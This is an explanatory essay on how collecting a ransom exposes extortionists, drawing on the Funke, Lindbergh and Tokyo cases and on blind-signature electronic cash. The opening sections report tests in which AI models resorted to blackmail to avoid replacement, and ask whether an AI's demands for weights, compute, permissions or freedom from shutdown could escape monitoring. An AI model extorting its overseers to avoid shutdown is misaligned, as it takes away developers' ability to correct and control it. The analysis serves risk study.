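# Collecting a ransom: how it exposes extortionists, and whether an AI's demands would expose it too

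## What collecting a ransom involves and why it exposes the extortionist

Extortion means threatening to do harm unless the target gives the threatener something. Kidnapping for ransom is its best-known form. Other extortionists threaten to bomb a shop, publish stolen files or leave a company's computers locked. The payer is whoever faces the demand, which may be a family, a company, a government or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI). The concession is what the payer gives, usually money, though some extortionists want the release of a prisoner, a permission or a promise not to act.

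To collect a ransom, an extortionist has to get hold of the money and turn it into something he can spend. This brings him, or someone who works for him, to a place or a record that the payer knows about, and police have used this since at least the 1930s. Other concessions, such as leaving an AI system switched on, don't have to be collected. That possibility has drawn attention since Anthropic, an AI company, found in tests that its models sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

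There is no sharp line between extortion and ordinary bargaining, in which each side threatens to walk away. The Alignment Forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes the two by comparing each outcome with the default, which is what would happen if nobody made a threat. In extortion, the target ends up worse off than the default whether they give in or suffer the threatened harm, and carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off too. A seller who walks away leaves the buyer where he started. Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of suffering on a very large scale, uses a similar definition in *Factors of extortion scenarios* and acknowledges that the default can be hard to determine.

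### From the demand to the shop counter

An extortionist has to demand a ransom, agree on an amount, collect the money, launder it and spend it. Much of what economists know about the early stages comes from Anja Shortland of King's College London, who interviewed insurers, negotiators and victims' families. She explained in The Conversation in 2019 that kidnappers seldom know how much a hostage is worth, so they open with an enormous figure and watch the reaction. If a payer offers a million dollars straight away, they learn that they can get more. Kidnappers settle when holding the hostage longer would cost more than the offer is likely to rise.

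Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) quotes a researcher's account of a Mexican case. Gunmen abducted the owner of a company, demanded $1 million and threatened to mutilate him. The family's adviser knew that earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000 and remarked that "we have yet to actually receive an ear". The owner's brother offered $40,000, then raised the offer by smaller and smaller amounts. On the sixteenth day the owner's wife pawned her rings, which brought the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted. The adviser then managed the handover, and the owner came home.

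After the handover, somebody may be able to recognise the ransom money. Laundering replaces it with money that has no visible link to the crime. For a cryptocurrency ransom, the equivalent step is the cash-out, which means converting the coins into ordinary money or goods. Until then, investigators can often follow the coins on a public ledger. Spending comes last, and it is also risky if the gang laundered the money poorly or not at all. Some gangs avoid most of this sequence with an "express kidnap", in which they take the hostage to a cash machine just before midnight and again just after.

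### Why the handover is hard for both sides

Shortland says in *Kidnap* (2019) that abducting people is relatively easy and that the hard part is concluding the deal without getting caught. In Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), she divides the difficulty into trust, bargaining and execution. The handover combines the problems of trust and execution.

Payment and release rarely happen at the same time, and no court will enforce the bargain. If the payer pays first, the kidnappers have the money and a hostage who could testify against them. They may kill the hostage or ask for a second ransom. If the kidnappers release the hostage first, the payer no longer has a reason to pay. The kidnappers must also send somebody to collect the money at a spot where police may be waiting, and thieves or a rival gang may get there before them. A middleman may take the cash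 and disappear.

Handovers also fail by accident. Greg Stejskal, a retired agent of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), describes one such failure in *Kidnapping for ransom is a bad business model* (2010). In Detroit in 1980, he watched from a van as a package of $50,000 lay behind a shop, where the mother of a kidnapped eight-year-old had left it. The package contained a transmitter whose tone would speed up if anyone moved it. After some hours, a rubbish lorry emptied the skip beside the package and set it down on top, which disabled the transmitter and left the banknotes in plain view. Nobody came, and after another hour the FBI had the mother take the money back. In Heidenheim, Germany, in 2010, a banker left a ransom for his wife at the arranged place, but the kidnappers never picked it up and the family lost contact with them. The kidnappers may have suspected or noticed police,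 according to RANE's *A Look at Kidnapping Through the Lens of Protective Intelligence* (2010). Watching a handover can therefore prevent the hostage's release.

Insurers have reduced some of these risks. All kidnap insurance passes through Lloyd's of London, where about 20 firms compete under common rules, and their consultants run the negotiation and the handover. Shortland reports that 97 or 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnapping return safely. The figure excludes terrorist kidnappings, because the law bars insurers from helping with those payments. The consultants' job is to bring the hostage home, and a handover that is safe for the hostage is presumably fairly safe for the kidnapper too.

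The insurers make up for this by keeping ransoms low. Shortland (2019) writes in *Held to ransom* that the final ransom should leave the kidnappers no economic profit, so that the crime attracts no newcomers. For many years, pirates in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for around $10,000. But in Somalia, a few nervous negotiators paid millions to settle sooner, and piracy there became a threat to world trade.

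### What police gain from collection

In another case Stejskal worked on, the ransom money led the FBI to one of the kidnappers after it had been collected. In November 1975 two men abducted Timothy Stempel, the 13-year-old son of a General Motors executive, and demanded $150,000. His father left the money behind a roller-skating rink. The FBI could not watch the spot without giving itself away, so nobody saw who took the package, and the kidnappers released the boy within a few hours. Agents then went door to door and learned that two customers had just spent several hundred dollars in cash at a clothes shop within a block of the rink. The serial numbers matched notes from the ransom. The customers had driven the kidnappers to the rink, believing the trip was to collect drug money, and they named one of the kidnappers. A search of his flat turned up $137,000.

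Police got three separate things out of this.

- **Identification.** The banknotes led to the drivers, and the drivers led to a kidnapper. Until then the FBI had no suspects.
- **Recovery.** About 91% of the ransom came back.
- **Deterrence.** If would-be kidnappers expect to lose the money or their freedom, an attempt is worth less to them and fewer will try.

The evidence for deterrence is the weakest. Stejskal recalls no successful kidnapping for ransom in more than 30 years in the Detroit division, and none at all in Michigan in the later part of his career. But this is one man's memory of one region, and it would not include families who paid without calling the police. The decline could also have other causes.

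Eliminating the pick-up would still leave other sources of exposure, because not every arrest begins with the ransom. In the 1980 case, the boy escaped by himself, and police identified the kidnappers through the house where they had held him. Schneier on Security's *Bizarre High-Tech Kidnapping* (2015) recounts the abduction of Denise Huskins, a Californian whose kidnappers had a drone ready to fetch the ransom so that no person would need to approach it. The FBI pursued them through the records of a phone call.

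Identifying extortionists achieves little if no police force can reach them. The ransomware group LockBit, which locked companies' computers and charged for the key, operated under its own brand name. In King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware*, Shortland explains that some states protect such groups.

Four questions bring out these differences, and they apply to any concession:

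1. What moves from the payer to the extortionist?
2. Who can see it move? Anyone who can, apart from the two parties themselves, is an outside observer, such as police, a bank or a cloud provider.
3. Does taking it reveal who or where the taker is? This is its traceability.
4. Can the payer cancel it or take it back once the threat has ended? This is its revocability.

The Stempel ransom was paid in banknotes, which could be traced by their serial numbers and came to the attention of a shopkeeper and, soon after, the FBI. Conversable Economist also quotes Shortland on a case in Yemen, where kidnappers of an aid worker asked for $500,000. After 36 days, a local sheikh indicated that a new generator for his village would be enough. A generator is bulky and easy to find, and a whole village can see it arrive. Yet Shortland mentions no arrest, and the aid organisation went on working there undisturbed.

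### The expected gain from an attempt

A short formula shows how much collection matters to an extortionist who cares only about money:

E = p[(1 − d)kR − dL] − C

Here E is the expected gain from one attempt, p is the chance that the payer pays, R is the ransom, and k is the share of the ransom left after laundering fees and seizures. The chance that collection leads to capture is d, and L is the extortionist's loss from capture, with prison expressed in money. C is the cost of making the attempt.

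In an invented case, an extortionist demands $1 million, has a 30% chance of being paid, spends $20,000 and would lose $2 million if caught. Collecting the ransom leads to capture one time in five, and laundering uses up 30% of the money. If the ransom is paid, the extortionist expects to keep 0.8 × 0.7 × $1 million = $560,000 and to lose 0.2 × $2 million = $400,000 through capture, for an expected net gain of $160,000. Multiplying by the 30% chance of payment gives $48,000, and subtracting the $20,000 in costs leaves $28,000. The table varies the chance of capture and the share lost to laundering.

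| Chance of capture (d) | Share kept (k) | Expected gain (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | $28,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 | $100,000 |
| 0 | 0.7 | $190,000 |
| 0 | 1 | $280,000 |

The same attempt would be worth ten times as much if collecting the ransom involved no risk or loss. But with k at 0.7, a small rise in d, to about 0.23, would make the attempt no longer worthwhile.

The formula also gives the smallest ransom worth attempting. With these figures, it is about $833,000 when d is 0.2 and k is 0.7, and about $67,000 when collection is free and safe. The Mexican gang's $99,814 would be worth attempting only in the second case. The figures in the formula are made up, but the results fit Shortland's observation that most kidnapping happens where governments are weak. Police try to change d and k. Insurers mostly keep R low, and RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, which Shortland wrote with Tom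 Keatinge and Jamie MacColl, adds that insurers can make the crime harder to commit, which raises C.

Holding R fixed hides one complication. The bracket in the formula resembles a payoff in a game that the German economist Reinhard Selten set out in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate it: a kidnapper who releases the hostage expects the ransom times the chance of escape, minus a penalty times the chance of capture, q. If police catch him, the family gets its money back. A higher chance of capture therefore makes the family willing to pay more, and the kidnapper's best demand is

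aW / [(1 + a)(1 − q)]

where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies and a, a number between 0 and 1, measures how readily the kidnapper kills in anger over a low offer.

If a is 0.5 and W is $3 million, the best demand is $1 million when there is no chance of capture. With a 20% chance of capture, it rises to $1.25 million, of which the kidnapper keeps $1 million on average, as before. In this model, all the deterrence therefore comes from the penalty and none from the risk of losing the ransom. Real families probably do not calculate this way, and many could not find the extra $250,000. The effect also depends on families getting the ransom back if the kidnapper is caught. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, apply Selten's game to ransomware and note that victims of one strain, CryptoLocker, recovered their files but not their ransoms. Victims who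 expect that outcome have no reason to offer more. Still, the model is a reason to be cautious about relying on seizure to deter extortionists who remain free.

### Collection beside credibility and cost

An extortionist with a perfect way to collect can still fail, because p may be close to zero. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann proposes three conditions for extortion to work well and gives an example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and pressing it costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from Bob.

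- What Alice stands to gain, divided by what she loses if she has to carry out the threat, should exceed 1. Here it is 1,000/500 = 2.
- What Bob loses by paying, divided by what he loses on top of that by refusing, should be below 1. Here it is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- The harm to Bob, divided by the cost to Alice of inflicting it, should exceed 1. Here it is 10,000/500 = 20.

Baumann offers the thresholds as rules of thumb and does not derive them. He expects extortion to fail if even one condition is unfavorable to the threatener. For instance, nuclear powers could threaten each other with immense harm, but they do not extort money from each other because retaliation would do them too much harm.

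Collecting the ransom mainly affects the first ratio. Suppose there is a 20% chance that police will trace the payment, return it to Bob and fine Alice $2,000. Her expected gain drops from $1,000 to $400 and the ratio from 2 to 0.8, so the threat fails Baumann's test even though Bob is just as vulnerable. Baumann's limiting case is an asset that cannot be transferred. If Bob had a doctorate instead of savings, Alice could threaten to erase it but would have nothing to collect.

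The other factors in *Factors of extortion scenarios* don't depend on collecting a ransom. Bob may doubt that Alice will press a button that costs her $500 once he has refused. He may have his own button. If it destroys $2,000 of Alice's money whenever she presses hers, the first ratio falls to 0.4. He may also pretend to comply and secretly sabotage what she wanted, which is easier if she cannot check.

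### The question that AI demands raise

In Baumann's speculative example of AI extortion, a system demands that an engineer, also called Bob, connect it to the internet. It threatens that if he refuses and it later takes over the world by other means, it will kill him. Baumann doubts that the threat is credible, because the system would have no reason to punish Bob after it had won, and he adds that the threat clearly fails if Bob can destroy the system. The handover, which is so difficult for kidnappers, hardly figures in the example, since Bob only has to connect a cable.

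The AI cases involve four kinds of concession: model weights, compute, permissions and freedom from shutdown. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Compute is the processing power, mostly on specialised chips, needed to train and run a model. Permissions determine what a running system may do, such as reading files, sending messages or changing code. Shutdown means that the operator stops the system, perhaps to replace it. The victim hands over a copy of the weights once, but must keep granting freedom from shutdown and can in principle withdraw it at any time.

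The kidnapping formula only partly fits demands made by an AI. A developer that receives a demand from its own model may already know which system made it, so identification may add little. "Capture" would mean shutting the system down or retraining it, and the loss L has no obvious value in dollars. But if the concession takes effect the moment the payer grants it, d is close to 0 and k is close to 1, as in the bottom row of the table. The AI cases therefore depend on whether receiving weights, compute, permissions or continued operation involves any step that an outside observer could see and interrupt, and on whether monitoring could add such a step if there is none.

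## Cash handovers: Arno Funke's department-store extortions, 1988–1994

Between 1988 and 1994 Arno Funke, a sign-writer from Berlin, bombed department stores belonging to two German companies and demanded money to stop. He was good at building devices that let him collect a package without meeting anyone, and police never caught him at a handover, but he collected the full sum only on his first attempt. German newspapers treated the affair largely as a comedy and disagreed about many of the details. The most reliable record is a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (1995), whose judges went through the attempts one by one because they had to decide how many crimes he had committed.

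### The payment that worked

On 11 May 1988 Funke wrote to the Kaufhaus des Westens (KaDeWe), a department store in West Berlin, and demanded 500,000 Deutschmarks (DM). Two weeks later his pipe bomb exploded in the store at night and did about DM230,000 of damage. He wrote again, threatening more explosions, and the management decided to pay. On 2 June a courier took the money onto a suburban train, while Funke waited by the line with a loaded gun. When Funke sent a radio signal, the courier threw the package out and Funke picked it up. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Store Extortionist Flees With $300,000* reported that police had confirmed his escape with the money, then worth about $300,000.

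Funke kept the pick-up place secret. The courier knew which train to board but not where the package would leave it, so anyone hoping to see the pick-up would have had to watch the whole line. The payer also put the full sum in the package. Funke travelled the world on the proceeds and married in the Philippines (Steve Crawshaw, *Comic Strip Blackmailer*, The Independent). For almost four years, nothing he spent led police to him.

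### Packages from moving trains

By the spring of 1992 Funke had DM100,000 left, and he targeted Karstadt, the country's biggest department-store chain. On the night of 12 June his bomb went off in its Hamburg shop, and he demanded DM1 million in a letter. Karstadt placed a newspaper advertisement in words Funke had chosen, "Uncle Dagobert greets his nephews", to signal that it would pay. Dagobert is Scrooge McDuck's German name, and Funke used it from then on.

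Karstadt had gone straight to the police, and every courier after that was a police officer. Funke kept using trains but built a container for an officer to attach to the last carriage, which a radio signal would release. A courier could no longer spoil the handover by throwing the package too late, but the courier still decided what went into the container and how firmly to attach it. Over the next six months, Funke used this device three times and went back to thrown packages in between. The BGH describes six drops.

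| Date | Where Funke waited | How the package was to leave the train | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 1992 | Near Neustrelitz | Release device | The way the courier had attached the package kept it on the train |
| 14 August 1992 | Near Reinbek, outside Hamburg | Release device | Funke got the container, which held DM4,000 |
| 13 October 1992 | Berlin-Charlottenburg | Thrown by the courier | It landed about 150 metres from the planned spot, and Funke fled |
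| 29 October 1992, around 2 p.m. | Potsdam | Thrown by the courier | The courier did not receive the signal clearly and kept the package |
| 29 October 1992, three and a half hours later | Berlin-Charlottenburg | Thrown by the courier | Funke noticed two police officers and ran |
| 5 January 1993 | Berlin-Pankow | Release device | The device fell off, but Funke could not find it |

Police could watch the station and the train but not the whole route. They still nearly caught Funke in August. Crawshaw writes that officers pulled the emergency brake and chased him by motorcycle and helicopter, but he escaped on a mountain bike. He hid the container and waited three or four weeks before opening it. It held four 1,000-mark notes wrapped around worthless paper.

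The train's speed protected Funke from the police but made the packages hard to find. At 100 km/h, a train covers 150 metres in between five and six seconds, so a courier who hesitated that long could drop the money beyond the stretch Funke had prepared. Funke then had to search an open railway line or leave without the package. On 29 October he was almost caught, if *Uncle Scrooge's luck finally runs out* (Eisenhammer, 1994) is right that an officer had him by the collar but slipped in dog dirt. The BGH mentions only that he noticed two officers keeping watch.

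After Karstadt sent the DM4,000 package, Funke concluded that only another explosion would make the company pay. On 9 September 1992 he bombed its Bremen shop, causing at least DM4 million of damage, four times his original demand of DM1 million. A bomb in Hanover six days later exploded at about six in the evening and left a shop assistant with ringing ears for four days. Paying in August would have been cheaper for Karstadt in the short run, but payment had not stopped Funke before. After KaDeWe paid, he spent most of the money and then demanded more from a different company.

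Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had to decide whether these drops were completed extortions or only attempts. The August 1992 drop counted as completed because Funke had received DM4,000 and spent it, even though the police had meant the money as bait. The October drops were only attempts, because the judges held that removing the package from the train caused no financial loss as long as officers were watching it.

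### The grit box and the rail vehicle

In 1993 Funke changed his approach, letting police know exactly where the package would lie but concealing his own way in and out. On 19 April he told the courier to leave the money, by now DM1.4 million, in a wooden box at a roadside in the Britz district of Berlin. The box looked like those used to store grit for icy roads, but it had a false bottom and stood over a manhole. Officers could watch it from every side without seeing anyone approach. Funke reached up from below, took the package, opened it on the spot and found scraps of paper. He left it there and escaped through the sewers.

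More bombs followed, in Bielefeld that May and in Berlin in December. On 15 January 1994 Funke again tried to collect the money underground, this time through a shaft beneath a grating in the Steglitz district. The officer acting as courier, who may have been stalling, first put a different package beside the shaft. By the time he dropped the right one in, Funke had lost his nerve and left.

A week later police put the full DM1.4 million in the package, the only time the BGH records them doing so against Funke. He had built a small battery-powered vehicle to run on a disused railway track in Charlottenburg. An officer loaded it, started it and watched it leave at about 50 km/h (Bridge, 1994, *Bolt screws up the perfect getaway*). At that speed it would reach Funke's hiding place, 900 metres away, in little more than a minute, and police had to keep up with it on a side road. Funke had cleaned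 the rails but missed a protruding bolt. The vehicle derailed just short of him, he fled, and police recovered the money.

### The telephone box

All these plans depended on instructions, many of which Funke gave by telephone. He could choose an unwatched stretch of railway, but he still had to call the people who were looking for him, sometimes at a time they expected. Police had already tried to exploit this. UPI's *Police catch extortionist 'Dagobert'* (1994) reports that 2,000 officers at one point staked out every public telephone booth in Berlin. According to Bridge, though, they had covered only the card telephones, and Funke happened to use a coin telephone.

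In the spring of 1994, an officer noticed a folding mountain bike in the back of a hired car in an area under surveillance near Funke's home. Funke had hired the car. Rubens adds in *Der Kaufhauserpresser Dagobert*, a podcast for learners of German, that Funke had once escaped on this bicycle, and that police followed him from the sighting until his next call. They arrested him in a telephone box on 22 April while he was arranging another handover. UPI attributes the arrest to a trace on the call. Both accounts could be true, but if Rubens is right, police had identified Funke before he made the call.

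So Funke's preparations for a handover exposed him, perhaps with help from something officers had seen at an earlier one. Each failed handover also added to his risk, because it meant more letters, more calls and another trip to a place that police might be watching. He went out to collect from Karstadt on eight days. If each attempt, with the calls leading up to it, had carried a 10% chance of arrest (an invented figure), the chance of at least one arrest in eight would have been 57%. An extortionist who never gets enough money to stop can therefore be caught even if his collection method is fairly safe on any one day.

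Funke's six bombs did about DM4.4 million of damage, according to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), and he collected DM504,000 in all. Estimates of what the police spent range from £4 million, in The Independent's *Dagobert, Germany's cult criminal, goes in the dock*, to "up to $20 million", in a UPI report. A Berlin court sentenced him to seven years and nine months. The BGH overturned the sentence, partly because the lower court had counted four crimes instead of ten. His final sentence was nine years, and he owed Karstadt DM2.5 million.

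### Watching, tracking and marking the money

Officers near enough to seize a collector at a drop are also near enough for him to notice them, as Funke did in October 1992. In the 1980 Detroit kidnapping, the FBI kept most of its agents out of sight of the package and relied on one man in a van. A colleague parked the van, walked off and left in another car, so that anyone watching would think the van was empty. According to *Kidnapping For Ransom*, the man inside was the agent Stejskal. He had two radios, one for talking to the other agents and one for picking up the transmitter in the ransom package.

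The transmitter was meant to make up for the agents' distance by alerting them to a pick-up, even if they couldn't see clearly through the van's small window, so that they could close in. But such a signal doesn't show what the person carrying the package looks like, and it stops being useful if the collector takes the money and leaves the wrapping behind. Funke did roughly that when he opened the package on the spot in the sewer under Britz. The Detroit transmitter failed before that stage because a rubbish skip landed on it.

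Recorded serial numbers work for much longer, because they are on the money itself. They led to an arrest in the March 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's 20-month-old son. On 2 April an intermediary, John Condon, gave $50,000 to a man in a Bronx cemetery who called himself John. The child was already dead. According to the NYC Municipal Archives' *The Case Against Bruno Richard Hauptmann*, investigators had listed the serial number of every note, and many of the notes were gold certificates, paper money that the United States was about to withdraw and that would soon be conspicuous when spent.

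Federal investigators sent booklets of the serial numbers to banks across the country. Shortly before the deadline for exchanging gold certificates, 1 May 1933, a man brought almost $3,000 of the ransom to a bank in New York. He gave a false address, and the lead went nowhere. Other notes surfaced one or two at a time, many of them along the subway line between the Bronx and Yorkville, a German neighbourhood in Manhattan. This narrowed down where the spender lived or shopped, but did not identify the person.

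In September 1934 a driver paid a petrol station manager with a $10 gold certificate and said he had a hundred more at home. The company had told its staff to look out for counterfeits, so the manager wrote the car's licence number in the margin of the note, according to Time's *4U-13-41*. A bank recognised the note as part of the ransom, and the number led to Bruno Richard Hauptmann, a carpenter in the Bronx. Police arrested him on 19 September, almost two and a half years after the handover, and found $14,590 of the ransom in his garage. A jury convicted him of murder, and New Jersey executed him in 1936.

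A list of serial numbers was not enough. The bank received nearly $3,000 of the ransom and learned nothing useful from it, while one $10 note solved the case because a stranger had written down something else about the man who spent it. Serial numbers also failed to identify the man known as D.B. Cooper, who carried out a hijacking in 1971. The American Numismatic Society's *Lindbergh Kidnapping Ransom Money* mentions that investigators matched some banknotes to the list from that case, but they never established who he was.

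### Giving up without being caught

Trouble collecting a ransom can also stop an unidentified extortionist. In February 2004 a group calling itself AZF, apparently named after a chemical factory that had exploded in Toulouse, threatened to blow up French railway lines unless the government paid it millions of euros. To prove it was serious, the group directed railway workers to a bomb on a viaduct near Limoges. Police thought the bomb was sophisticated enough to be the work of an explosives expert.

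The government answered through advertisements in the newspaper Libération and sent a helicopter with the ransom. Officials then said that the crew had been unable to find the transfer point. In March a woman telephoned to demand another delivery, and officials told her that the weather was unsuitable. Later that month AZF announced in a letter that it was suspending its threats. The group disappeared without collecting the ransom, leaving police with no one to arrest.

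In February 2024, twenty years later, a court convicted a 76-year-old self-taught inventor of making the bombs and leading the scheme, along with a woman who had helped him. There was no larger group. He said he had wanted the money for environmental inventions. He received five years in prison, one of them suspended.

The government's excuses and the failed deliveries probably helped end the threat, but they cannot fully explain why it ended. In the same weeks, on 11 March, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 193 people, and an extortionist who only wanted money may well have decided that this was a bad time to threaten trains. Funke faced the same sort of obstruction for almost two years, and it made him plant more bombs. A payer who obstructs a handover therefore risks dealing with an extortionist who will respond with further attacks.

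### How often the money leads to an arrest

A handful of cases cannot settle how dangerous it is to collect a ransom, because examples can be found to support either answer. Klaus-Peter Sabotta sabotaged German railway lines in December 1998 and demanded DM10 million. Police arrested him the same month when he came for the ransom at a motorway filling station in Bavaria. Funke, however, collected the KaDeWe ransom without being caught at the handover.

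A clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve, would be better evidence than either. Stejskal says police identified and prosecuted all the kidnappers in the ransom cases of his three decades in the Detroit division, but like his other recollections, this is not an official count. He adds that in two of those cases the kidnappers killed their victims despite receiving the ransom.

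Even an official rate would not measure exactly how often collecting a ransom exposes extortionists. It would leave out victims who paid and never called the police. It would also count every arrest alike, whether police caught the extortionist at the drop, as with Sabotta, or found him through the money he spent, as with Hauptmann. It would even include the Detroit kidnappers, who never came for the package. To measure the effect of collection, researchers would need to know how police first identified each offender.

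Famous cases are also misleading because most of them became famous through an arrest and a trial. The KaDeWe extortion went unsolved for nearly four years, while Funke was satisfied with the money he had collected. It might have stayed unsolved if he had invested that money or found steady work. Many similar cases may never have been solved, and a history based on famous cases will leave most of them out.

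How easily a ransom can be collected also depends on the local police. Berlin's police had thousands of officers, helicopters and a company willing to keep working with them through years of bombings, and they still took 22 months to catch Funke after the first Karstadt bomb. In the Ann Arbor Observer's *The Stempel Kidnapping*, Stejskal acknowledges that police in some countries are indifferent to kidnapping or take part in it. He writes that ransom kidnapping is still common where police are feeble or corrupt, such as in parts of Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. If the police there are not watching, or are getting a share, a kidnapper may need no radio signal or false-bottomed box and can send somebody to fetch the bag.

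## Bank cards and untraceable electronic cash: a Tokyo kidnapping and the “perfect crime” paper

With a bank transfer, nobody has to hand over a bag of cash. The payer credits an account, and the extortionist later withdraws the money from any cash machine. A kidnapper in Tokyo tried this in the 1970s, and police arrested him at a machine. In *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes*, von Solms and Naccache (1992) used his case to warn that he would have got away with the money if his bank had issued a kind of untraceable electronic cash that cryptographers were then developing.

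### An account under a false name

According to the "perfect crime" paper, a man opened an account at a Tokyo branch of the First Kangyo Bank, deposited ¥15,000 and received a card. About a month later, someone kidnapped the baby of the actor Masahiko Tsugawa. A man calling himself Kobayashi threatened to kill the child unless ¥5 million was paid into the account immediately.

Police soon found that Kobayashi was a false identity. They had the bank's central computer track cash-machine transactions as they happened and put officers near every machine. Some days later they caught Kobayashi trying to withdraw money with his card.

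Von Solms and Naccache took the story from a 1976 French book, and they got the actor's first name slightly wrong. They say the kidnapper opened the bank account in the early 1970s. Tsugawa married in 1973, so the kidnapping probably happened between then and 1976. They do not say what happened to the baby.

The false name hid Kobayashi's identity, but the police did not need to know it to find him. His card was linked to the account that held the ransom. He could use any cash machine in the city, but the bank's computer immediately registered which one he chose, revealing his location while he was still there. In Berlin, police had to guess which point along a railway line Funke would choose.

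Until Kobayashi withdrew the ransom, it was only a figure in the bank's own books, so the bank could presumably also have deleted it or blocked the card. But the police needed him to believe that the money was there so that he would keep visiting cash machines.

### How a bank signs a coin it cannot recognise

The cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures in 1982 to stop banks and other organisations from compiling dossiers on their customers. An ordinary digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If a bank signs the serial number of an electronic coin, nobody else can forge the coin. But the bank can record who received the coin and recognise it when a shop deposits it.

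With a blind signature, the customer disguises the number before the bank signs it and removes the disguise afterwards. This is a little like putting a slip of paper in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip, which the bank never reads.

The version that von Solms and Naccache describe uses RSA, a standard signature method. All its calculations are "mod n", which means dividing each result by a fixed number n and keeping only the remainder. The bank makes n by multiplying two large prime numbers that it keeps secret. Anyone can cube a number mod n, but only someone who knows the primes can find a cube root. The bank's signature on a number is that number's cube root mod n.

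The customer picks a secret number x and calculates f(x), where f is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The customer also picks a random number r, called the blinding factor. The coin then goes through four steps.

1. The customer sends the bank B = r³f(x) mod n.
2. The bank takes one unit of money from the customer's account, calculates D, the cube root of B, and sends D back.
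3. The cube root of r³ is r, so D is r times the cube root of f(x). The customer divides D by r and is left with C, the bank's signature on f(x).
4. To pay, the customer gives a shop x and C. The shop checks that C³ equals f(x) and asks the bank whether anyone has already spent this coin.

For example, let n be 33, which is 3 × 11. Anyone checking a signature cubes it, so the public exponent is 3. The bank's private exponent is 7, which undoes the cubing because 3 × 7 = 21 and the 21st power of any number mod 33 is the number itself. Suppose f(x) is 5 and the customer chooses r = 2.

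| Step | Calculation | Remainder after dividing by 33 |
|---|---|---|
| The customer blinds the coin | 2³ × 5 = 40 | 7 |
| The bank signs | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 |
| The customer removes the blinding | 28 ÷ 2 = 14 | 14 |
| The shop checks the signature | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 |

The bank's record of the withdrawal contains 7 and 28. When the shop pays the coin in, the bank sees 5 and 14.

The bank cannot connect the two pairs by trying out blinding factors, because every valid coin fits. With r = 4 instead of 2, the same 7 and 28 would have produced a coin with the value 13 and the signature 7. (4³ × 13 is 832, which leaves 7, and 7³ is 343, which leaves 13.) Some blinding factor would connect any coin a shop brings in to this withdrawal, and to every other withdrawal. Even unlimited computing power would not reveal the right match, because the bank's records do not contain it.

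With n = 33, anyone can find the primes and forge coins, so a real bank would use a number hundreds of digits long. The function f blocks an easier forgery. Anyone can pick 14 as a signature and cube it to get 5, but to spend the result they would also need an x for which f(x) is 5.

### A ransom in the newspaper

Von Solms and Naccache then retell the Tokyo case with this kind of money. Kobayashi chooses a long list of secret numbers and a blinding factor for each. He mails the blinded numbers to the authorities and threatens to kill the baby unless they sign every one and publish the results in a newspaper. He buys the newspaper and divides each printed number by its blinding factor to get a valid coin. Then he frees the baby. If each coin were worth ¥10,000, a ransom of ¥5 million would take 500 of them.

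Anyone in Tokyo, including the police, could read the page, but only Kobayashi would have the blinding factors. The handover would be public but would not reveal who had collected the money or where. Karstadt used its newspaper advertisement only to tell Funke that it would pay, whereas Kobayashi's newspaper would contain the ransom itself.

Recording serial numbers would not help either. In the Lindbergh case, investigators could list the notes because they had them before the kidnapper did. Here the kidnapper chooses the serial numbers, and the bank first sees them when a shop deposits the coins, mixed with those of all its other customers. In the formula for an extortionist's expected gain, the chance of capture through collection drops to about 0, and the share of the ransom he keeps rises to about 1.

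Kobayashi could still get caught in other ways, and von Solms and Naccache call only the financial side of the crime perfect. He would have to abduct a baby, hide it, post a letter and bring the baby back, and any of these might give him away. In their scenario he also opens a bank account to get a smart card. That leaves a record, and he may not need the account, since the authorities sign his numbers directly.

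Petersen and Poupard (1997) left kidnapping out of the attacks they tried to prevent in *Efficient Scalable Fair Cash with Off-line Extortion Prevention*, because they thought cryptography obviously could not help against it. They focused on quick attacks that don't require the attacker to be there in person. An extortionist who makes his threat over a computer network and has no hostage to guard comes much closer to a perfect crime than Kobayashi would have.

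Von Solms and Naccache thought blind signatures had benefits for privacy and did not want to abandon them. They proposed no fix, but suggested that researchers develop more formal ways to check new protocols for conflicts of this kind. Other cryptographers soon proposed specific changes.

### Letting a judge trace the coins

In *Fair Blind Signatures* (1995), Stadler, Piveteau and Camenisch proposed coins that stay anonymous unless a judge intervenes. After a crime, the bank shows the judge its record of a withdrawal, and the judge works out which coin came from it. Some of their designs also let the judge trace a suspicious coin back to its withdrawal, which is useful against money laundering. In a ransom case, the bank already knows which withdrawal paid the kidnapper and needs to find out where the coins went.

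In one of their designs, the customer prepares, say, 40 blinded candidates for a single coin. Each contains the coin's number and a number identifying the withdrawal, both encrypted so that only the judge can read them. The bank picks 20 candidates at random and has the customer remove the blinding from those. It keeps their encrypted contents in case the judge needs them, and signs the other 20 together as the coin.

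To hide the coin from the judge, a customer would have to put a false coin number into exactly the 20 candidates that the bank opens. If even one of these contained the true number, the judge could find the coin, and if any of the other 20 contained a false number, shops would reject the coin. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 candidates out of 40, so a guess would almost certainly fail. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires sending a lot of data, and they also give more compact designs.

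This makes the ransom traceable again. Once the judge has recovered the ransom coins' numbers, the bank can circulate them to shops, as investigators did with the numbers of the Lindbergh notes. A shop that checks coins electronically could raise the alarm while the customer was still at the counter, much as the cash machines did in Tokyo.

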